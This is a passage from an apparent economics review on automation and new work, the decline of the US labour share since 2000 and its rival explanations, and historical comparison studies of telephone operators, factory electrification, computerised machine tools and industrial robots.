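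Each measure on its own explains only 8 to 18 percent of the variation between industries. So the residual partly reflects automation and new tasks, but most of it could reflect something else.

Their strongest check rules out the textbook explanation that technology only makes workers or machines better at what they already do. Productivity would have had to grow several times faster than it did to explain the changes in labour shares that way. They also find that output and productivity grew faster in industries with larger changes in task content, which measurement error would not obviously produce. But that test adds displacement and reinstatement together, so it cannot show that the industries with falling labour shares became more productive.

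### Counting new job titles

When census clerks find several people whose descriptions of their jobs fit no title in the index, they report the job to managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The index gained "Sommelier" in 2010, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Mental-health counselor" in 1970. People did all of these jobs before they were listed, so a new title usually marks when a speciality became common.

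Autor and colleagues left out job titles that only reworded existing ones, identifying them partly by hand. For example, they rejected "Software applications developer" because "Software developer" was already listed. They also searched digitised books and found that the typical new title entered the index around the time its use in print peaked, or up to a decade earlier.

The researchers estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers. However, the Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that workers were spread evenly across the titles within an occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 5 percent of its workers as doing new work.

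For the 2026 paper that the MIT Stone Center summarised, the same researchers later gained access to the workers' own descriptions. They matched each description to the closest title and accepted new titles only if the match was good. The older method implies that about one in three workers holds a job introduced since 1970, but the direct count found 18.3 percent. If the 60 percent figure is too high by the same proportion, the true share is about a third. The researchers cannot extend the direct count of today's workers to titles from before 1970 because the census codes changed.

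The discrepancy is even larger for the 1940s. Using the older method's data, Esposito and Zhang (2026) report in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that 26.7 percent of work in 1950 was under titles added in the previous decade. The direct count gives 4.9 percent. A reorganisation of the index inflated the first figure, and the strict matching may have lowered the second. Even so, the claim that most people do work that did not exist in 1940 is no longer reliable.

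### Has new work slowed down?

Direct counts show no clear decline in the importance of new job titles in recent decades, but there should be one if Acemoglu and Restrepo are right about weaker reinstatement. In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers held jobs introduced in the previous two decades, and in 2011–2023, 18.3 percent held jobs introduced over about five decades. Both work out to between 3 and 4 percent a decade, although employment in new titles probably doesn't build up at a steady rate.

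The older estimates disagree. Autor and colleagues estimate that job titles added in the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent of work in 2000, whereas an earlier study by Jeffrey Lin puts the share at 4.4 percent. Lin's series falls by about half between 1980 and 2000, which is consistent with a slowdown. The series from Autor and colleagues rises from 3.8 percent in 1990 to 11.4 percent in 2000, but that jump is hard to interpret because the Census Bureau made few updates to the index in 1990.

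A new job title also differs from a new task in the model. The work it describes raises an industry's labour share only if its ratio of pay to capital income is higher than that of the industry's existing work. The number of new titles could therefore stay constant while the reinstatement effect weakened.

Patents offer a better test of whether the balance has worsened. To link patents to jobs, Autor and colleagues converted the text of each patent and job description into numbers that represent its meaning, then kept the closest 15 percent of matches in each decade. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmenting because it matched the services that beauticians sell, while a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counts as automating because it matched the tasks of mail handlers.

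Employment and wage bills grew in occupations with more augmenting patents and shrank in those with more automating ones. Automating patents did more harm after 1980 than before, but augmenting patents did not bring more benefit. This agrees with the industry accounts, which use entirely different data. But the researchers warn that their measures are too rough for firm conclusions about the change over time, and some of the links between patents and occupations are loose. For example, they count a wash-and-wear coat as automating the work of laundry staff, although no machine took over the washing.

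### Who gets the new work

Autor and colleagues found that between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including many middle-paid jobs in factories and offices. After 1980, new professional jobs replaced the missing middle-paid jobs for college-educated workers, while most of the replacement for other workers was in low-paid personal and health services.

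The direct count confirms the shift. In 1950, more than four in ten workers in new jobs were in production or clerical occupations, while in 2011–2023 more than four in ten were professionals or managers. Among people with less than four years of college, production and clerical jobs fell from over 40 percent of new work to under 25 percent. These workers could still find plenty of new work, for example as nurse's aides, but it paid less than a machinist had earned a generation earlier.

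The pay premium for new work is small. Workers in new jobs earn about 2.5 percent more than similar people in the same detailed occupation, or 1.8 percent more after also allowing for industry and county. The premium is about 4.7 percent for titles added since 2000 and 1.6 percent for those from 1980 to 2000. Jobs from the 1970s pay slightly less than older ones. This fits the researchers' view that the premium fades as skills spread, though they cannot check whether the jobs from the 1970s ever paid more.

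### Looking for work that AI has created

The census index last gained titles in 2018, so it cannot show any new work created by large language models. Most other research has the same limitation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that studies of AI and jobs naturally focus on existing occupations. Some researchers have therefore turned to CVs, job advertisements and records of new firms.

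Nordfors (2026), in *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, looked for a new AI occupation in 8.2 million American CVs from August 2022 to January 2026. Nordfors, who works for a company that runs CV-writing websites, reasoned that members of a real occupation share a specialised vocabulary and have otherwise similar careers. A distinct AI vocabulary formed in early 2024, but the people who used it were data engineers, marketers and project managers who had added AI to their existing work, and they did not become a recognisable group.

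Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counted advertised job titles that mention AI in six countries in early 2026. In five of the countries, more than half of these titles were outside technology occupations. Facilities Dive reports that the number of American professions with such titles had more than tripled since 2022, but that several of the jobs had "existed for decades". Autor and colleagues would probably discard many of these titles as rewordings. Nordfors cites a figure of 1.3 million new AI-related jobs from the World Economic Forum and LinkedIn, which has the same problem because it does not show how many of those jobs involve new tasks.

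Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, look for new work in new firms. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million American jobs a year, while existing firms lost about 0.96 million on balance. By 1998, firms that had opened since 1978 employed 42 percent of workers. These numbers overstate the link with new tasks, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs, and many new firms do old kinds of work, such as restaurants that hire waiters.

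Their comparison of industries is more relevant to the timing of new work. By 1982, industries more exposed to automating patents had already lost more jobs at existing firms. The corresponding gains at new firms seem to have come later, but the estimates for 1998 are too imprecise to establish that they happened. If the pattern is real, statistics will show losses from a new technology years before the offsetting gains. Esposito and Zhang propose a "net reinstatement ratio" to track the balance between losses and gains, and warn that late recording of new work makes displacement look worse than it is.

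In data up to the first quarter of 2026, industries more exposed to language models had neither unusual job losses at existing workplaces nor unusual job creation at new ones. Other studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found that applications and registrations for new businesses rose by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI can help with founding a company, though many of these businesses may never hire anyone.

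## Why the American labour share has fallen since 2000

The labour share in American businesses outside farming fell from an average of 61.7 percent in the 1990s to 55.5 percent from the start of 2020 to mid-2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute most changes in an industry's labour share to changes in who or what does its tasks. Other economists blame these changes on tax avoidance, imports, dominant firms or weak unions.

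### The latest figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) puts the labour share at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. BLS had published a lower figure, 52.8 percent, for the second quarter, but it has since revised its data back to 2021. The levels below combine the official 53.0 percent with the index in BLS's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), and are accurate to about a tenth of a point.

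| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share (%) | 54.8 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 53.4 | 53.0 |

The labour share fell by 1.4 percentage points between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to the revised November data. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) uses the September data, which showed a fall of 2.5 points, from 55.3 to 52.8 percent.

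The figure is workers' share of the output of businesses outside farming, though journalists often call it a share of GDP, as in the headline *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026). These businesses produce about 76 percent of GDP. The rest comes from farms, government, non-profit institutions and households, whose output includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves.

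In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 4.5 percent, output prices 4.1 percent and productivity 2.1 percent. The product wage therefore rose by about 0.4 percent, and the labour share fell by 1.6 percent of its level. Consumer prices rose less than output prices, so the consumption wage rose by 1.0 percent, which was still less than productivity.

The newsletter Platypus Economics estimates that one percentage point of national income is about $300 billion a year, or nearly $2,000 per worker, so a five-point fall in the labour share costs each worker about $10,000 a year. This assumes that output would have been the same without whatever lowered the share. That is reasonable if the share fell because firms gained the power to charge more, but automation normally raises output, so if it was the cause, the loss to workers would be smaller.

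### Owners who are also workers

The BLS assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees, which affects the trend in its published labour share as well as the level. In 2013, Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated that this method produced about a third of the published decline.

Corporate accounts avoid this problem because corporations have no self-employed workers, but they have a similar one because the owner of a small company can often choose whether to take income as salary or as profit. Until 1986, most such companies were ordinary corporations, which pay corporate tax on their profits, so their owners saved tax by taking a salary. A tax reform that year encouraged them to become S corporations, which pay no corporate tax because their profits are reported on the owners' personal tax returns. At 2017 rates, a high-earning owner of an S corporation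 saved 3.8 cents in tax on each dollar taken as profit instead of salary.

Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, used tax records to follow 183,000 firms that switched to S-corporation status between 2000 and 2012. In the year of the switch, reported labour payments fell by 2.29 percent of sales and reported profits rose by a matching amount. New machines are very unlikely to have caused such a sudden change in exactly that year. The largest firms showed no such response, so the correction for all S corporations is smaller, 1.22 percent of sales. It raises the corporate labour share in 2017 by 0.89 percentage points.

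Many law firms, consultancies and hedge funds had also organised as partnerships, which the national accounts do not count as corporations. These firms spend much of their income on pay for work, so leaving them out lowers the corporate labour share. Counting them as corporations adds another 0.79 points.

The published corporate labour share fell from 62.9 percent in 1978 to 57.9 percent in 2017. Smith and colleagues conclude that the two effects account for 32 percent of this fall, leaving about 3.4 of the 5 percentage points. In their corrected series, all of the decline comes after the early 2000s, which makes the break around 2000 look sharper.

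Both corrections come to about a third, but they apply to different series, so they should not both be subtracted from the same fall. The tax correction also matters for the industry accounts, because more than half of it comes from skilled services such as law, medicine and finance. If a dentist starts to take profits instead of a salary, Acemoglu and Restrepo's method records displacement in dentistry even though the work has not changed.

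### Software, depreciation and tariffs

National accountants used to treat software as a running cost. They now count it as investment, which raises measured output and so lowers the measured labour share, by more when firms write more software. Suppose a firm has value added of $100 million and pays $60 million in wages, some of it to programmers who write software worth $5 million for the firm's own use. Its labour share is 60 percent under the old rules. Counting the software as investment raises its value added to $105 million and lowers its labour share to 57 percent.

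In 2020, Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued that counting software, research and other intellectual property as capital explains the entire long-run decline in the labour share. But this redefines capital more than it corrects an error. The firm in the example does own something valuable, and its owners will receive the income from it. The finding is therefore better evidence of which kind of capital gained than of whether labour lost.

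Software also loses value quickly. If the firm's existing software loses $4 million in value in the same year, deducting this from output brings the labour share back to 59 percent. The usual labour share can therefore fall because owners have to replace their equipment more often, even if they are no richer.

Tariffs also distort the figure. BLS divides labour income by output valued at prices that include taxes on production and imports, which go to neither workers nor owners. Suppose a product sells for $100, of which $55 goes to labour, $37 to capital and $8 to the government. If a new tariff adds $2 to the price, labour's published share falls from 55 to 53.9 percent, but its share of the income going to workers and owners stays at 59.8 percent.

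In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken leaves these taxes out. His measure of the labour share still fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, so the correction barely changes the long decline. But it removes the more recent decline, leaving no fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, when his data end.

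The published share then fell by one point in two quarters. BLS's accounts for non-financial corporations separate profits from taxes, depreciation and interest, so they show who received the money in the first of those quarters. The figures below, calculated from the BLS indexes, show the percentage change in each group's share of output.

| Share of output going to | 2017 to Q2 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 |
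|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | −6.9% | −0.8% | −1.6% |
| Depreciation, production taxes, interest and transfers | −6.5% | +4.0% | −2.9% |
| Profits before tax | +45.7% | −3.4% | +10.4% |

In 2025, the shares going to labour and profits both fell, while the share in the middle row, which includes tariffs, rose. This supports Prakken's correction for that year. In the first half of 2026, however, the profit share rose and the other two fell. The same is true of the whole period since 2017, so neither depreciation nor tariffs can explain the fall in labour's share in these companies.

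In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, a post for the technology policy think tank ITIF, Long (2026) argues that shareholders have gained less than people suppose. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68 percent, while dividends and interest rose by 52 percent. After-tax profits rose by 113 percent, but companies kept most of the increase to reinvest. Rental income, much of it notional rent on people's own homes, rose by 92 percent.

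The point about homes does not affect the BLS figure, which excludes owner-occupied housing. Profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders, who usually benefit through a higher share price. Long is right that a lower labour share does not by itself show who gained, but in this case the corporate accounts suggest that owners did.

Of the individual corrections, only the redefinition of software removes the fall in the labour share since 2000. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve similarly said in November 2026 that the share began to fall in 2001 and that a downward trend persists after adjustments, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

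### The rival causes

The cause of the fall has to be something that changed inside industries, because the accounts do not support a shift from factories to offices as the explanation. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, divides the economy into fourteen sectors and examines 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024. In all three periods, almost all of the fall in wages' share of output occurred within sectors.

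**Automation** fits that description. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement exceeded reinstatement by enough to lower demand for labour by about 10 percent over the thirty years after 1987. That start date is hard to reconcile with the tax-corrected corporate labour share, which did not begin to fall until the early 2000s. The evidence for automation is strongest in manufacturing, because the tax correction barely affects large manufacturers, and they therefore account for more of the remaining decline.

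In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman proposed **cheaper capital goods** as an explanation. They estimated that about half of the worldwide fall in the labour share occurred because computers and other equipment had become much cheaper relative to consumer goods. Unlike explanations based on American tax law or American unions, this one can account for falls in many countries.

Cheaper capital lowers labour's share of income only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated it at about 1.25 by comparing countries. Suppose the labour share is 62 percent and capital becomes 25 percent cheaper relative to labour. With an elasticity of 1.25, the labour share falls to about 60 percent. With an elasticity of 0.7, which is typical of other estimates, it rises to 64 percent. In that case, cheaper computers would have raised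 labour's share unless they also took over people's tasks.

Recent high returns on capital are another difficulty, since more investment should have brought them down. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that the return on capital in non-financial corporations rose after the pandemic and was still at that higher level in early 2026.

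**Dominant firms** can lower the labour share by growing, even if no firm cuts the share of its value added that goes to workers. Suppose small shops pay 70 percent of their value added to workers and a large chain pays 50 percent. If the chain grows from a fifth of the industry to half, the industry's labour share falls from 66 to 60 percent. In 2020, David Autor and colleagues found that much of the fall in American data came from the growth of firms with low labour shares, and that the fall was largest in industries where sales had become most concentrated. The tax correction strengthens their case, because the missing labour income was mostly in medium-sized firms.

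This evidence does not show whether the large firms won by being more efficient, which would lower prices, or by weakening competition, which would raise markups. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average American markup rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. With constant returns to scale and an unchanged labour share of costs, that rise would cut the labour share by a quarter, from 62 to about 47 percent. The actual fall was much smaller, so either some of the higher markup paid for overheads such as research, or the estimate is too high.

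**Imports** fit the timing best, since China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and American companies could then move more labour-intensive work abroad. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin considered this the leading explanation in 2013, because the labour share had fallen most in the industries where imports had increased most. That is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Restrepo's industry accounts, in which Chinese imports made no difference to task content. Chinese imports also cannot easily explain why profits gained so much after 2017, when the United States was raising tariffs on those imports.

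**Weaker unions** would explain why owners keep more of the gains even when workers are hard to find. Before 2000, the labour share usually recovered late in an economic expansion, as low unemployment helped workers bargain. Liberty Street Economics finds no meaningful rebound in the next two expansions, and econjared notes that the share has recently been falling despite low unemployment. Stansbury and Summers argued in 2020 that a loss of worker power fits falling labour shares, high profits and low unemployment better than rising markups do.

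The decline of unions does not explain the timing of the fall well, because American unions had been shrinking for decades before 2000 while the labour share was fairly stable. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin also compared industries and found only weak support for unions as the cause. Workers can lose bargaining power in other ways, such as when employers threaten to move a factory abroad, but those losses are hard to separate from the effects of trade and automation.

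Equitable Growth's *The productivity slowdown and labor's income share* describes a less familiar theory, in which slower productivity growth lowers the labour share through people's decisions about education. On this theory, the share should arguably have fallen earlier than it did, because the slowdown began in the 1970s. The share has also kept falling since the end of 2019, even though productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle.

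### Why the contributions do not add up

Grossman and Oberfield (2022) reviewed the literature in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* and concluded that it explains the decline "many times over". By the estimates above, cheaper capital goods explain half of the fall, the statistical treatment of the self-employed a third, and the treatment of software all of it. The rise in markups would explain more than all of it. The studies cover different countries and periods, but those differences are not enough to reconcile them.

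The causes of the fall are hard to separate, partly because they overlap. Cheap computers help a retailer automate its warehouses, coordinate suppliers in Asia and expand across the country. One economist may measure equipment prices, another imports and a third the retailer's market share. Each will find a correlation with the falling labour share, so they can attribute the same lost percentage point to different causes.

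Grossman and Oberfield also warn about conclusions drawn from cross-sectional data, such as comparisons between industries, which may not show how much automation changed the national labour share. Suppose the labour share falls by 4 points in an industry that automates and by 1 point in one that does not. If the first industry makes up a fifth of the economy, the 3-point difference implies that automation lowered the national share by 0.6 points. That estimate may be wrong because displaced workers may look for jobs in the second industry and push down pay there, or customers may move their spending between the two. The comparison also leaves out anything that affects both industries equally.

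Grossman and Oberfield do not think economists are close to a consensus on why the labour share has fallen. A combination of technology and the growth of dominant firms fits the evidence better than any single cause, and trade was important mainly in the 2000s. The evidence is not precise enough to show exactly how much each contributed.

### Productivity and typical pay

The fall in the labour share accounts for only part of the gap between productivity and typical pay. From 1980 to 2025, productivity rose by more than 90 percent and hourly pay by 33 percent, according to EPI figures reported by McGeever. If pay had kept up with productivity, it would now be more than 40 percent higher.

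The labour share fell from an average of 62.4 percent in the 1980s to about 54.2 percent in 2025. That decline alone would leave pay about 13 percent behind productivity, which is roughly two fifths of the total shortfall of about 30 percent. This estimate is rough because EPI measures productivity for the whole economy and after depreciation. The rest of the shortfall comes mainly from inequality between workers and from price indexes.

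Critics of EPI's chart object that it adjusts pay for consumer prices and productivity for output prices. Using the same index for both would make the gap smaller, but the chart would no longer show whether workers can buy more. The other main criticism, from Rognlie, is that typical workers' productivity may have risen more slowly than average.

Stansbury and Summers avoided much of this dispute by asking whether pay grows faster when productivity does. They found that from 1973 to 2016, one extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median and average pay. For production and non-supervisory workers, the group in EPI's chart, the figure was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

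Pay can be strongly linked to productivity and still fall further behind it. Suppose 80 percent of productivity growth passes through to pay, while something else, such as weaker unions, lowers pay growth by one percentage point a year. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year, pay grows by 0.6 percent. If productivity grows by 3 percent, pay grows by 1.4 percent. Faster productivity growth therefore raises pay growth, even though the gap widens in both cases.

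Recent years look broadly similar. BLS reports that productivity grew by 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, while average real hourly pay grew by 0.1, 2.2 and 1.4 percent. Pay and productivity both grew fastest in 2024, but pay grew more slowly than productivity in all three years. Three years of data are weak evidence, particularly because falling inflation also helped real pay in 2024. The older result also comes from a period when most new technology left people with plenty of other tasks, so it may not hold for AI that can do a much wider range of work.

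### AI and the fall of 2025–26

AI cannot have caused most of the decline. The labour share has fallen nearly nine points since the 1990s, and about seven of those points had been lost by the start of 2024, when few companies had done more than experiment with language models. Liberty Street Economics finds that the fall after the pandemic resembled those in earlier business cycles, although its comparison of industries ends in 2024.

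The more recent fall is harder to judge. Part of the decline during 2025 reflects tariffs. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, hourly pay rose by 1.7 percent, output prices by 2.2 percent and productivity by 1.4 percent. Productivity would have risen by 1.1 percent at its long-run rate, so its faster growth accounts for only about a sixth of the drop in the labour share.

Inflation was more important. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a spring and summer of oil-driven inflation, when prices rose faster than pay. Employers usually adjust pay less often than prices, so a burst of inflation can temporarily lower the labour share without any change in how people work. If that is the main cause, the share should recover somewhat as pay catches up.

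Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate AI. He credits older automation, capital spending and tighter cost control. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Barr said in November that AI had caused "relatively little displacement" so far, though he saw signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. Total hours worked rose by 0.2 percent over the year to the third quarter.

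AI could still have a smaller effect on the labour share. So-so automation or the threat of AI could lower it without a visible jump in productivity or job losses. The AI boom could also raise the share of profits because the companies that sell chips and computing power are growing and need few workers. Much of the equipment is imported, which limits how many American jobs the investment creates. Net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023.

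A few quarters of national data are not enough to separate these effects from those of inflation and tariffs, and data revisions have recently moved the labour share by more than half a point. AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but the evidence does not suggest that it is the main cause.

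## Comparing exposed and unexposed workers, from telephone exchanges to robots

National figures cannot isolate one machine's effect on jobs or pay, because tariffs, inflation and much else change in the same year. Economists therefore compare people who were exposed to a machine early or heavily with similar people who were not. Caprettini and Voth compared English parishes in this way to study threshing machines and riots, and other researchers have compared American cities, counties and industries to study telephone exchanges, electric motors, machine tools and robots. These comparisons provide the best evidence on who loses work to a machine and what those people do next, but much weaker evidence on whether machines raise or lower pay across a whole economy.

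### How the comparison works

Suppose 40 percent of young women have jobs in each of two towns, and one town's telephone exchange switches to machines. Ten years later, 39 percent of young women in that town have jobs, compared with 42 percent in the other. The first town's share fell by only one percentage point, but if it would otherwise have risen to 42 percent too, automation lowered it by three points.

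This calculation works only if the two towns would have followed the same trend without the machine. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the towns followed similar trends before it arrived. They also look for a reason unrelated to the labour market why one town got the machine first, and check whether something else changed at the same time.

The comparison also assumes that the machine does not affect the second town. If women who lose their jobs move there and compete for work, employment in the second town suffers too, and the comparison understates the harm.

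### Telephone operators

In 1920, the telephone company AT&T employed more than 1 percent of American workers outside farming. Many were young women who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In the 1880s, inventors had developed mechanical switching, which lets callers dial numbers themselves, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021).

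Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 began switching to dial telephones by 1940. A city's size mattered most in determining when it switched, because manual exchanges became unwieldy as the number of subscribers grew. Chance also played a part. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in 1939. Among cities of similar size, young women's employment had followed similar trends before the switch.

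The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a city switched to dial telephones. To find out what happened to women already in the job, Feigenbaum and Gross had to trace them through changes of surname at marriage. They used family trees from a genealogy website to link about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these women with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods, and checked how the difference between the two groups varied between cities with and without dial telephones.

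Most operators left within ten years anyway, but the change to dialling reduced their chance of staying by 8 percentage points, or about a third. Women over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of it, were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Those who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have had. The census did not ask about earnings until 1940, so this figure uses typical pay in each occupation and leaves out any pay cuts within an occupation.

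Younger women who reached working age after the change did better. The lost operator jobs had employed 0.66 percent of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. Yet the share of this group in work was 0.03 percentage points higher than the comparison predicted. The true effect could plausibly lie between a fall of 0.8 points and a rise of 0.9, so the employment rate alone does not show that any of the lost jobs were replaced.

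The kinds of work that grew are more persuasive evidence. Among young women with jobs, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. Other jobs' combined share had to rise as the operators' share fell. But if women had simply spread out in line with existing jobs, secretarial work would have gained less than 0.2 points and restaurant work less than 0.1. The new mix of jobs paid about 1 percent less overall and 2 percent less for women aged 16 to 20.

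Cheaper or better telephone service does not explain the new jobs. AT&T usually raised its rates after a changeover, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, so it was so-so automation at best for customers. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for women who were now available, which would be a reinstatement effect. But they did not find this pattern in restaurant work, and employment recovered less well in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

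The evidence on pay is much thinner. Feigenbaum and Gross could compare wages only in the 1940 census, and they cannot rule out a rise or fall of 10 percent. Young women kept finding work, but nobody knows whether they accepted lower wages to get it.

### Electric motors and machine tools

Electricity's share of the power used in American factories rose from 10 percent in 1900 to 80 percent in 1930, according to *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025). Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues studied the effects of electrification in large urban counties between 1890 and 1940 in *Powering Up Productivity* (2020). Early power lines could not carry electricity cheaply over long distances, so factories within about 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant had an advantage. Industries that already used a lot of energy had the most to gain. Fiszbein and colleagues therefore asked whether these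 industries pulled further ahead of others near hydroelectric plants than elsewhere.

With a plant nearby, an industry with fairly high energy needs gained 4 percent in labour productivity by 1900, and about 11 percent by 1920, relative to one with fairly low needs. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without using location, they found clear gains only in 1930, as earlier historians had reported. Leaving out location therefore made the gains appear to arrive about thirty years later.

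Employment also grew on average, but many of the new jobs were for low-skilled production workers, and skilled craftsmen became a smaller part of the workforce. The labour share fell relative to less affected industries, although the estimate is statistically significant only for 1920.

The gains also depended on the size of local firms. Cheap power led to much higher output and employment where firms had been small in 1890, while productivity rose but employment grew less where they had been large. Fiszbein and colleagues suspect that large firms faced less competition and kept the savings as higher markups instead of cutting prices. This fits the theories of market power, but they have no price data and used firm size as a rough guide to competition.

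From the 1970s, computers began to control the lathes, drills and boring machines that skilled machinists had guided by hand. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, measured how exposed seven metalworking industries were to this change. They combined the types of tools each industry used in 1958 with how quickly Japanese, German and Italian exporters computerised each type. Aircraft makers relied on boring and milling machines, which were computerised early, while carmakers used more of the tools that were computerised later. Because the measure depends on foreign exporters, it is less likely to reflect American employers' reasons for automating.

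The figures below compare industries that differ by 10 percentage points in exposure, roughly the gap between aircraft and cars in 1990.

| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed industry |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | +9% |
| Production workers | −11% |
| All workers | −6% (not statistically clear) |
| Workers with a college degree | +19% |
| Labour share | −1.6 percentage points |

The fall in the labour share disappears when Boustan and colleagues control for imports or for changes in the workforce. Even without those controls, the fall is too small to offset a 9 percent gain in productivity. Since average pay equals productivity times the labour share, this implies that average pay in the more exposed industries rose relative to the others. But part of that rise must reflect graduates replacing production workers.

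Boustan and colleagues also compared 722 local labour markets between 1970 and 2000. Where exposure was 3 percentage points higher, the share of the population working in metal manufacturing fell by 3.2 points more. Total employment hardly changed, because other factories employed more people and men found work in shops and warehouses. Some displaced workers may have retrained, since college enrolment among men without a degree was 2.5 points higher in the more exposed industries, compared with an average of about 5 percent.

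The job losses were concentrated among non-union workers. Unions may have bargained for job guarantees, as the United Auto Workers did when General Motors re-equipped a New Jersey plant in 1984, or unionised firms may have adopted the new tools more slowly. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. About 45 percent of metalworkers belonged to a union in the early 1970s, compared with around 10 percent in 2010, so fewer later workers had this kind of protection.

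Some of these results are fragile because they come from only seven industries. An earlier draft of the paper, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, reported that total employment rose in exposed industries, while the later version reports a fall, but not a clear one. The findings on productivity and production workers have been more stable and remain in the version that the *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2025).

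### Robots

Industrial robots, which weld, paint, assemble and move parts, became common in the 1990s. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. They predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the spread of robots through those industries in Europe.

They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, cite these figures as consistent with displacement outweighing the productivity effect in industries that use many robots. If 60 percent of adults work, the fall in employment amounts to about three jobs per robot. The fall in wages would cost a worker on $50,000 about $210 a year, or $210,000 across the thousand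 workers.

The estimated effect is large for a single robot, and it may partly reflect other changes in the same factories, although Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots' effects differed from those of other equipment and computers. Four industries account for around 70 percent of robot adoption, so anything else that hurt those industries after 1990 could also distort the estimate.

Germany uses more robots per worker than the United States, but Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that German regions with greater exposure gained enough service jobs to make up for the manufacturing jobs they lost. Many factory workers stayed with their employer and took on new tasks. Among telephone operators, by contrast, the women already in the job lost the most, while newcomers adapted.

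Boustan and colleagues point out that Germany and Japan, where studies find no job losses or even gains, have stronger unions and more job protection. Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation, that these countries were running short of middle-aged production workers, is equally plausible. Two or three countries are too few to decide between the two explanations. Even if new service jobs replace all the lost factory jobs, they may pay less.

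Boustan and colleagues place the employment effect of computerised machine tools between those of electrification, which created jobs, and American robots, which destroyed them. This ranking would fit the task model if electricity saved the most money and robots the least. But the studies cover different periods and use different comparison groups, so the ranking is only suggestive.

### Adopters and their rivals

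Studies of individual firms often reach more positive conclusions. Boustan and colleagues cite four that compare firms that bought robots or other industrial equipment with competitors that did not. Productivity, output and employment all rose at the firms that bought the equipment. But studies of Dutch firms by James Bessen and colleagues found that workers lost out even at the firms that automated.

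Firms that automate can add jobs while their industry loses them, because they take sales from rivals. Suppose two furniture makers each employ 100 people and sell 100 tables a week. One buys robots that cut the labour needed for each table by 20 percent, and it lowers its prices.

| | Tables sold before | Tables sold after | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 100 | 140 | 100 | 112 |
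| Firm without robots | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Both firms | 200 | 210 | 200 | 182 |

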